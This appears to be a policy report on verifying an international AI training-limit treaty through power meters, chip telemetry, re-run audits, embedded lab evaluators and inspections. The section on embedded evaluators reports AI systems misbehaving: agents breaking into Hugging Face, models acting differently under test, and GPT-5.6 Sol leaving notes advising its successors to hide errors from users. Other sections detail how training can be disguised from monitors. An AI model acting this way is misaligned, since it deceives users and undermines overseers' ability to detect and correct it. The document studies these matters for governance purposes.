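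All of this applies to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state that tried could hide even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They stress that this is very uncertain and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can. Informants might also reveal a site that no sensor would detect.

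Even without concealment, the smallest site that satellites can find with some confidence has around 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is 625 times the limit in the draft treaty. Below that size, inspectors would have to rely mainly on chip records.

The table separates what researchers have measured from what they judge likely. The training times assume that the chips run at half their peak speed and work together without losses.

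| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations | Measured | Judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | 100 MW | Under 6 hours | Analysts followed construction at a known site of this size | Easy to find if not hidden, and difficult but not impossible to hide |
| **10,000** | 10 MW | 2 days | One classifier found every site above 10 MW in its sample | Mostly detectable if not hidden, uncertain if hidden |
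| **5,000** | About 6 MW | 5 days | No result at this size | Hard to distinguish from other buildings |
| **1,000** | 1 MW | 23 days | The classifier missed sites of 1.2 and 3.2 MW | Very hard, because the cooling looks ordinary |
| **100** | 0.1 MW | Nearly 8 months | No result at this size, but the classifier missed two sites of 0.5 MW | Practically impossible to find from outside |

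## Checking what declared chips are used for: experiments

A state could declare every chip it owns, admit inspectors to every data centre, and still break a limit on training. Most of its chips would be running finished models for ordinary customers, and a forbidden training run could take place in the same buildings. Inspectors walking past the racks would see the same machines either way, so they would need evidence of what the chips are computing, preferably without learning an honest operator's secrets.

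### How training differs from inference

Training and inference both pass data forward through a model. Training then adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's numbers should change, and an update that changes them. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward one. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

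Power draw in large training runs also rises and falls regularly. Thousands of chips compute together, draw less power while they exchange results, and repeat the cycle about once a second. Inference usually has no shared cycle, because requests arrive at different times and the chips handle a changing mix of them.

Training a model across groups of chips requires far more traffic between them than sending text does. Two groups jointly training a model with 100 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) may have to exchange about 200 gigabytes at each update, at two bytes per parameter, while a thousand-word answer takes only a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest restricting the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that text can pass but joint training becomes impractical. Like separate ballast tanks on oil tankers, this restriction would prevent most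 violations instead of catching them. It would become less effective as developers learned to train with less communication.

A verifier can also repeat a computation to see whether it gives the logged result. This is fairly easy for inference, since each request is a short calculation. In training, every step depends on the one before, so the verifier needs copies of the model saved during the run in order to repeat only part of it.

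### One meter for a whole data centre

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a single power meter could detect training from the rhythm of its power use. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated the data. Each simulated site had one main job, either training or inference, that accounted for 90 per cent of the AI workload's peak power. It also had four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adapt existing models. They based their model of training on published measurements, including a drop in power of about 30 per cent while chips communicate. They devised the model of inference themselves and had not checked it against real recordings.

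The training rhythm drifts, because every chip has to wait for the slowest one. The detector therefore follows a moving frequency. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping pieces and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies. It then looks for the path through those frequencies with the highest score:

V = (total strength along the path − total size of the jumps) / number of pieces.

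Strength is the logarithm of the signal at one frequency relative to the median across all frequencies, and each jump to the next frequency subtracts one point. Training scores well because its signal stays strong and changes frequency slowly. Inference produces scattered peaks, and a path that jumps between them loses points. The team set the threshold at about 0.91 so that 1 per cent of simulated inference sites would exceed it.

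The detector caught every undisguised training run with moderate drift and 96 per cent of those with the largest drift. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98 per cent without drift but only 23 per cent with moderate drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, because detection fell to 33 per cent with only one. If a site has equipment that smooths the power it draws from the grid, the meter also has to sit between that equipment and the chips.

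Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight kinds of disguise at various strengths, 46 combinations in all. The detector still caught at least 95 per cent of five-minute recordings in 43 of them. A 1 per cent false-alarm rate for each recording would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site, so they also combined the recordings into a single test with a target false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. This test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest operation. The strongest disguise escaped it in about one run in seven after a day, but required 93 per cent more compute.

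The figure of 93 per cent more compute comes from training a model of only 30 million parameters, so it may be different for a large one. The extra compute may also be less of a deterrent than it seems, because if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a state could make up for it in about seven months.

The detector detects a rhythm that other work can also produce. In a related test, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that were not real training, including a regular cycle of inference requests, and their classifiers labelled each one as training at least 97 per cent of the time. A treaty that permitted small training runs would add to the problem, because a permitted run could also set off an alarm.

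### How much computation a meter can rule out

The verifier might instead try to infer the amount of computing from the total energy used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive a limit from what the verifier doesn't know:

largest hidden computation = (uncertainty about declared work + uncertainty about overhead) / least energy per hidden operation.

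Both uncertainties are amounts of energy. Suppose the declared work could have used between 60 and 80 units, and cooling and other overhead between 15 and 20. A total reading of 100 would then be consistent with no hidden work, but also with up to 25 units of it. Hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, which is a second limit.

In measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, the undeclared work that could go undetected was at worst 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for the kind of arithmetic the operator had declared, so the meter rules out almost nothing. The figure can exceed one because chips perform some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. If the verifier can also repeat the declared work under the same conditions, and the operator accepts further restrictions, the figure falls to 0.059.

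If the same 6 per cent applied at a site with 100,000 H100s, the hidden computation could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about two days.

### Sensors on single chips

A sensor close to the chip gives much more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models absent from its training data.

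Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. When the classifier had examples of three disguises and was tested on the fourth, it caught at least 99 per cent of the training in three of the four cases. For the remaining disguise, it caught between 48 and 88 per cent, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects when the model updates raised this to at least 98 per cent. But they designed the rule for that disguise, so the higher figure is weaker evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one.

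Rahman and Tajdari tried to detect training from the chip's own readings of power, temperature, memory use and other quantities, taken once a second. They tested nine types of Nvidia chip in about 1,400 runs. Their classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate overall and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work as training. If one chip in a thousand were training, around 97 per cent of the flags would be false.

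Over five rounds, the two researchers alternately invented disguises and improved the classifier. In the last round, the disguises came from someone who knew how the previous version worked. The improved classifier caught between 43 and 87 per cent of these when that particular disguise was new to it. When training was spread over up to eight chips, it caught at least 99.6 per cent, partly because traffic between the chips provided more evidence. That is encouraging, since a large forbidden run would need many chips.

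These classifiers learn what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead built a detector that learns only what the declared work looks like and flags everything else. He recorded the current of one H200 for 23.4 hours while it ran a small model of 168 million parameters. The detector found all 188 scored periods of training hidden within declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

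The chip was idle for most of those 8.8 hours. It ran declared inference for less than half an hour without a false alarm, so the true false-alarm rate during declared inference could still be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour at a site with 100,000 separately monitored chips. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may have nothing to do with AI. The detector was in alarm almost constantly when Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI work.

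The method depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If the recording omits a permitted task, the detector usually raises constant alarms, so the verifier knows something is wrong. If the recording is contaminated, the detector may miss real training. Kimpson therefore recommends that verifiers witness the recording and regularly test the detector with work they know to be training.

### Re-running a sample of the declared work

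The operator could also keep a log of its computations. A verifier would pick some entries at random and repeat them in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the declared work probably took place. This check would miss any work left out of the log, so Scher and Thiergart would also add up the chip-hours that the confirmed entries used and check whether enough are left unaccounted for to allow a violation.

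*Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains that an auditor who repeats a correct computation may not get exactly the same result, because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. An AI chip adds many numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests it handles together. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the number of requests handled together changes with the load on the server.

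One remedy is to accept small differences. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI* (2026) describes a system that accepts a repeated result only if its distance from the original is below a limit. The parties set both the limit and the measure of distance in advance, so they have less to argue about afterwards.

The error rates depend on the limit. Suppose honest entries differ from their re-runs by 1 unit on average and false entries by 2.5, and the differences in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. A limit of 2 rejects about 2 per cent of honest entries and accepts 16 per cent of false ones. Lowering the limit to 1.5 raises the share of honest entries rejected to 16 per cent and cuts the share of false entries accepted to about 2 per cent.

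If the verifier keeps the limit at 2 and checks three false entries, the chance that all three pass falls to 0.4 per cent. But the chance of wrongly rejecting at least one of three honest entries rises to nearly 7 per cent. More checks do not help if a false entry always stays within the limit.

Comparing many small outputs can reveal a large change. *DiFR* reports that a statistical test could almost perfectly identify a model running at much lower numerical precision from 300 tokens (short pieces of text). That is a fairly large change, however, and a test that tolerates some differences may still miss smaller ones.

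Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, thinks that verifiers often don't need a tolerance. He repeated inference on several Nvidia chips and got results that were identical to the last bit whenever the chip type, software, model format and number of simultaneous requests were the same. The exceptions came from a few software routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Most of the conditions stay fixed while a model runs, so the operator would mainly have to log the number of requests at each step.

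Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so a verifier might not need the same chips as the operator. If this works on a large scale, verifiers could use rounding errors as evidence of which hardware and software produced a result. He tested only inference, so it remains to be shown that the same precision is practical for long training runs.

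### Six layers of verification

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combine methods like these in a scheme with six largely independent layers. They think each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, and that several together would make up for one another's weaknesses. The readiness column gives their view as of July 2025.

| Layer | What it checks | Failures it could reveal | Readiness |
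|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Records that the chips keep of their own activity | False accounts of what a chip ran | Some features are common, but not secure enough; older chips may need replacing |
| **Network taps** | Data passing between chips | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Could be added to existing chips, but needs more research |
| **Power meters and other sensors** | Physical signals, together with re-runs of declared work | False logs, or more computing than the logs explain | Could be added to existing sites, but needs new sensors and trusted computers |
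| **Whistleblower programmes** | Reports from staff | Any violation that staff know about, including hidden sites | Nearly ready, with uncertain results |
| **Interviews** | Whether staff give consistent accounts | Any violation that staff fail to conceal | Nearly ready, with uncertain results |
| **National intelligence** | Information from spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Any violation, including hidden sites | Already in use, but hard for other countries to check |

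Baker and colleagues drew on published research and 18 expert interviews, and found a plausible answer to every problem they identified. Most of those answers were untested designs, and the team expected that states could evade the technical layers until research had advanced a good deal. The experiments of 2026 are part of that research and have mostly concerned power measurements and re-running, which belong to the third layer.

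The layers may also be less independent than they look. For example, data from network taps and power sensors is compared with the same operator's declaration, so a convincing false declaration could defeat both.

The scheme is also meant for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers much smaller and shorter activities, so it would need closer monitoring than the scheme provides.

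### Chips that report their own use

Chips could help to verify their own use through attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running and an outsider checks the signature. Nvidia already sells some of the hardware for this. Its chips with "Confidential Computing" can run approved code in a protected area that keeps the data secret from the chip's owner. Scher and Thiergart think this could let one country test another's model without seeing how it works, but they doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

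A treaty would need a broader record that reliably shows everything the chip did over weeks or months. Current Nvidia chips provide the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used, but the operator controls the software that reports them, and so could falsify them. The two researchers list what is missing: a protected way to read the measurements, signed messages that nobody can alter or replay, and proof that the monitoring software is genuine. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that tamper-resistant readings and attested monitoring firmware (the basic software built into a device) do "not yet exist".

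Another option is to put a separate secure processor beside the chip, in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Until such a device is available, verifiers might use measurements that do not rely on trusted firmware. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores measuring how long certain operations take and how memory behaves. These measurements give statistical signs that a chip is busy, but they do not show what it computed.

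Even a finished design would take time to spread. Millions of chips without it are already in use, and both governments would have to trust whoever made the new chips. China might reasonably suspect a security feature designed by an American company. Baker and colleagues list comparing a finished chip with its published design as an unsolved problem.

### From the laboratory to a state

In these experiments, the researchers generally invented both the disguises and the detectors. A state could assign far more people to designing disguises and give them years. It would therefore be a mistake, when calculating deterrence, to treat a 99 per cent detection rate against a few known disguises as the probability of catching a state that has prepared a new one.

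The tests were also small, with probes on single chips and groups of at most eight chips in the telemetry experiment. A forbidden run might use thousands of chips for weeks, which could make it easier to find, since one failure of the disguise might be enough. But the state would control the building, the staff and the power supply. Nobody tampered with the probe in the laboratory, but inspectors at a real site would have to protect it for as long as the treaty lasted.

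A method that is accurate in one place may not be accurate in another, as happened when American seismologists applied their Nevada formula to Soviet tests. A detector trained on the normal power use of one data centre could wrongly flag an honest operator at another, or miss a dishonest one. Kimpson and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from recordings of the monitored site, made while the verifier knows that no training is taking place. The verifier would need the host's cooperation to get these recordings, as with the Soviet test data.

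## Inspectors, evaluators and informants, and what follows a finding

Power meters and chip records may show that a data centre is training a model, but not whether the developer tested the model honestly, whether its safeguards work, or whether its researchers are pursuing a forbidden method. To check those obligations, inspectors have to read the developer's records, test its models and talk to its staff. American AI companies began admitting outsiders to do this in the autumn of 2026. The companies volunteered and no foreign government took part, so their experience is only a rough guide to how treaty inspections would go.

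### Evaluators inside a laboratory

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories that develop advanced models. According to an interview in The Indian Express, evaluators would have continuing access to training, and checkpoints would apply once a model showed specified dangerous capabilities. Amodei also wanted the evaluators to publish their main findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised evaluators "employee-like access" the same month.

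Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, explains why this is not enough. A model can cause harm inside the company long before release, such as by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models, and a model may recognise that it is taking a test. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's AI agents broke into a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that testing the finished model could not have prevented this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

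An evaluator inside the laboratory could confirm that the company ran the safety tests it reported, repeat some of them, and check whether its monitors catch misbehaviour. With access to internal logs, the evaluator could also check reports of incidents. For example, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports a claim by California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". To check compliance with limits on research, the evaluator could read the training code and ask why a run used an unfamiliar method, but this would not reveal a secret project in another building.

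Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims by the developer. One claim Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that training did not reward models for subverting their controls. Evaluators could refute this claim with one clear counterexample, but they could not fully prove it, however many checks found none.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

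A good test result offers little assurance if the developer then deploys a different model. A company might retrain the model after the test, or a government might keep another version for its army. Baker and colleagues therefore separate two tasks: verifying that a model and its outputs were produced as claimed, and verifying the results of tests on it.

For the first task, an evaluator can compute a hash, a short number derived from all the numbers in the model. Changing even one of those numbers almost certainly changes the hash. A secure chip could later report the hash of whatever model it was running, or a verifier could recompute a sample of the deployed model's answers and compare the results. The hash does not cover the software around the model, so the evaluator would also have to record things such as the model's standing instructions, its tools and the filters that block dangerous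 requests.

Even an unchanged model may behave differently after the test. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI which found that models may act differently when they know someone is testing them. It also reports that OpenAI found a model called GPT-5.6 Sol had, during training, left instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users.

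Evaluators therefore need records of ordinary use. Suppose a model never misbehaves in tests but does so in one of every 1,000 real tasks. An evaluator who reads 3,000 randomly chosen records has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example. An evaluator who recognises only half of the examples must read 6,000 records for the same chance of catching one. Companies will hesitate to hand over so much customer data, and armies will be even more reluctant to share their records.

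### How far the companies have carried this out

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over publication as of 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve whole reports and only removed confidential information.

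In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

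The evaluators' access is much narrower than an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to staff, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI approves which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that the company expects to deepen the arrangement.

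Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme as voluntary work with credible partners but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right, at least for this first phase. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which asks for less, and did not mention the promise. If access stays this narrow, OpenAI will have kept the less demanding of its two commitments and dropped the other.

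One of Apollo's terms would be useful in a treaty. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This would show readers where evidence is missing without revealing the information itself.

### What Chinese regulators may inspect

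Chinese regulators have legal powers that American evaluators lack, but they use them at a different stage. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that China's binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China. Regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind such a service, and some services must pass a security assessment before launch. The rules do not give an independent evaluator a continuing presence in a laboratory while it develops a model.

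A separate Chinese safety framework lists risks similar to those that worry Amodei, including models that deceive evaluators, escape from test environments or improve themselves. It calls for developers to check safety during training, but it is only guidance. A model that a company uses internally could therefore fall outside the binding rules. Zhao adds that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service either.

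China already reviews models before release to control what they say, and MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, points out that this system would adapt easily to safety reviews. This would help China supervise its companies, but an American government would still have to rely on Chinese officials to report what they found. China would likewise have to rely on evaluators whom American companies choose and can dismiss.

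Amodei's essay proposed slowing AI development along with measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to judge such a proposal by its effect on competition as well as on safety.

### Interviews and protected reporting

Staff can reveal violations that no instrument would detect, including secret research. Inspectors could interview engineers separately, ask them the same questions about a training run, and compare their answers with one another and with the logs. Baker and colleagues note that the reliability of interviews depends on how well the people involved can lie. They say better lie detection might be possible but warn that governments could abuse it.

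Protected reporting lets staff go directly to inspectors. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection as a way for employees to vouch credibly for their employers' claims. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting such reports to treaty violations and keeping them confidential, so that a state has less reason to fear leaks of its other secrets.

The chance that someone reports a violation depends on how many people know about it and how much they fear the consequences of reporting it. If 200 people know, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there is an 87 per cent chance that the inspectors will hear from at least one. If fear reduces each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the overall chance falls to 18 per cent. In practice the chances would not be independent, since punishing the first informant would silence many others.

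Even an ordinary employer can create such fear. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Employees who believe the account may keep quiet even if it is wrong.

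A law can protect employees who report their company, because they can sue. If the state is the violator, it controls the courts and the police and can charge an informant with espionage. A treaty could forbid that prosecution, but the government could bring a different charge. Domestic protection is therefore weakest for people who know about a secret government project.

Some protections for informants do not depend on the violator's good faith. Inspectors could interview fifty people privately for an hour each, so that the host could not tell who had talked. Other states could promise asylum to informants and their families, though relatives still inside the country would remain exposed. An approval rule like OpenAI's would be a serious flaw in a treaty, because informants would first have to tell the host what they wanted to report. Inspectors would also have to check every report against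 physical evidence, as the Curveball case showed.

### Challenge inspections of data centres

A report from an informant, a shortage in the chip records or an unexplained power reading could lead to a challenge inspection, though no AI agreement provides for one yet. Inspectors would probably ask to enter a named building within hours, count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the register and examine how the host had connected them. Under managed access, the host could cover screens and keep inspectors out of unrelated rooms.

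Inspections should work better for finding undeclared chips than for learning what those chips were used for. Thousands of chips, with their cabling and cooling, are hard to remove overnight, but an operator can stop a training run at once and carry away the model on a small storage device. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing beside a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Inspectors would therefore need protected records from before their arrival.

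Inspectors would also need to arrive quickly. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a training limit that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach in about two days, so even inspectors who arrived within 12 hours might be too late to interrupt a run. They could still establish that the site existed, and if the state had not declared it, that would be a clear violation.

### Proving compliance without revealing everything else

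On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They draw on past cooperation and ask how the US and China could turn broad aims for AI safety into claims that each could check. For example, "the developer ran this test on this model before release" is specific enough to check, unlike "the developer manages its models responsibly".

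The paper discusses three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Embedded evaluators are an example of the first, cryptographic proofs of the second, and monitoring devices in data centres of the third. Combining them makes sense because each has gaps. A proof about one computation cannot reveal hidden computers, and an evaluator may notice signs of a secret project but cannot check trillions of operations. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more testing, as well as work with governments and companies. They present no agreement between the governments, but a joint paper at least gives officials on both sides a common set of options.

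Cryptographic proofs appeal to people in both countries. Lawfare explains how one state could run an agreed program on its private data and show only the result, while letting the other confirm that it used the right program and data. For example, the program might add up the operations in a training run and report only whether the total was under the limit. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong likewise argues that cryptography can prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. The Oxford group adds that the most sensitive computations would need heavy investment in security.

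A more doubtful article, published in War on the Rocks in August 2026, considers a modest treaty under which the United States and China must declare large training runs and let each other monitor them, with no limit on their size. The article argues that even under this treaty, better monitoring exposes more secrets, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. A series of simple confirmations could reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments. Combined with satellite images and data on hiring and power use, they might show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power. The other side could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

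The article therefore sets a requirement it calls filterability. Monitors should be able to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by the monitors to ignore everything else would not meet this requirement. The article acknowledges that nobody knows whether filterability is possible against a determined state.

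These arguments are partly about different secrets, namely what a computation contains and when it took place. A proof can hide the contents, as Lawfare says, and still reveal the timing. The parties could hide more about timing by reporting once a month instead of after every run, but a forbidden run that took a few days might then go unnoticed for weeks. How much a state can safely reveal about timing is a military question and can't be settled through cryptography.

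### From a suspicion to a decision

In the War on the Rocks proposal, a technical secretariat run by both countries would compare records of chip use with chip inventories. If the records and inventories did not match, the secretariat would ask for managed access. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one.

A joint body can establish facts, but it may be unable to rule that either government broke the agreement, since each could block a finding against itself. It would be safer to let the secretariat publish its measurements without a vote and leave each government to judge them. For AI incidents, IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing body, modelled on existing talks about military encounters at sea, whose work would include consultation and review after an incident. Such a review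 could explain an accident before either side called it a violation.

How much proof a government needs depends on what it plans to do. Let P be the probability of a violation, B the benefit of responding if there is one, and C the harm from responding if there is not. A response is worthwhile if P × B is greater than (1 − P) × C, which means that

P > C / (C + B).

With invented values, the thresholds could look like this:

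| Response | Harm if the party is innocent | Benefit if it is cheating | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ask for an explanation** | 1 | 19 | 5 per cent |
| **Demand a challenge inspection** | 10 | 40 | 20 per cent |
| **Suspend part of the treaty** | 60 | 60 | 50 per cent |
| **End the treaty** | 180 | 60 | 75 per cent |

The standard of proof should vary with the response. If inspectors needed near certainty before they could ask to enter a building, they would rarely get the evidence needed to justify a stronger response.

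A refusal to admit inspectors is also evidence of a violation, but its strength depends on how often honest states refuse. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a state is in violation, and violators refuse 80 per cent of challenge inspections. If honest states refuse 30 per cent of the time to protect other secrets, a refusal raises the probability of a violation to 40 per cent, which in this example is too low to justify a suspension. If managed access reduces honest refusals to 5 per cent, a refusal raises the probability to 80 per cent. Better protection for secrets would therefore make it harder to use secrecy as an excuse for refusing. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could also define refusal as a violation in its own right.

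Agreeing on the response to a breach beforehand makes the penalty more credible and leaves less to argue about in a crisis, but a good penalty is hard to find. The usual response is to stop observing the same rule, but if both countries then train models above the agreed limit, they increase the danger they wanted to avoid. Other penalties, such as more inspections, a smaller chip allowance or lost trade, would keep the limit in place for both sides.

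Some monitoring equipment might also be able to switch chips off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, so that no single government could misuse this power. In a treaty between two states, the accused state could then veto a shutdown, unless the two states also gave others a vote.

### Whether governments overlook violations to save a treaty

A government with strong evidence of a violation may still decide to say nothing. Keith Payne, an American nuclear strategist, argues in his foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) that Washington values the process of arms control so highly that it is reluctant to confront violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Dodge adds that the United States follows treaties to the letter while its adversaries ignore them when they are inconvenient.

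Some earlier cases support Payne. Norway, for example, stayed silent about Soviet whaling to keep the Soviet Union in the convention. But the United States also spent years accusing the Soviet Union, on weak evidence, of exceeding the nuclear test limit. It left the INF Treaty over Russia's missile and answered Russia's suspension of New START with countermeasures. These cases do not show a consistent habit of ignoring violations. Dodge is also openly hostile to arms control as Washington has practised it.

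Scholars of the management school believe that most breaches are not deliberate. If they are right, tolerance is not necessarily weakness, and a government may get better compliance by quietly asking for an explanation and offering help than by making a public accusation. The United States and the Soviet Union took a similar view when they agreed to tolerate slight, unintended breaches of the nuclear test limit.

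How much of that tolerance an AI agreement should allow depends on the obligation. A state that submits its chip register late does little damage if it soon corrects the lapse. But a single training run over the agreed limit may produce a model that nobody can be sure of deleting, so a government that waits to see whether the violation recurs may act too late to prevent the harm the treaty was meant to prevent.

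Payne reports that Dodge proposed a "Red Team" within the American government to guard against wishful thinking. Such a team could make officials less likely to ignore a violation, but a team that succeeds by finding faults may find too many. Embedded evaluators have the opposite incentive, since an evaluator who depends on a laboratory for access may hesitate to offend it. A treaty could reduce both problems by having each team record, before seeing the evidence, what result would change its mind.
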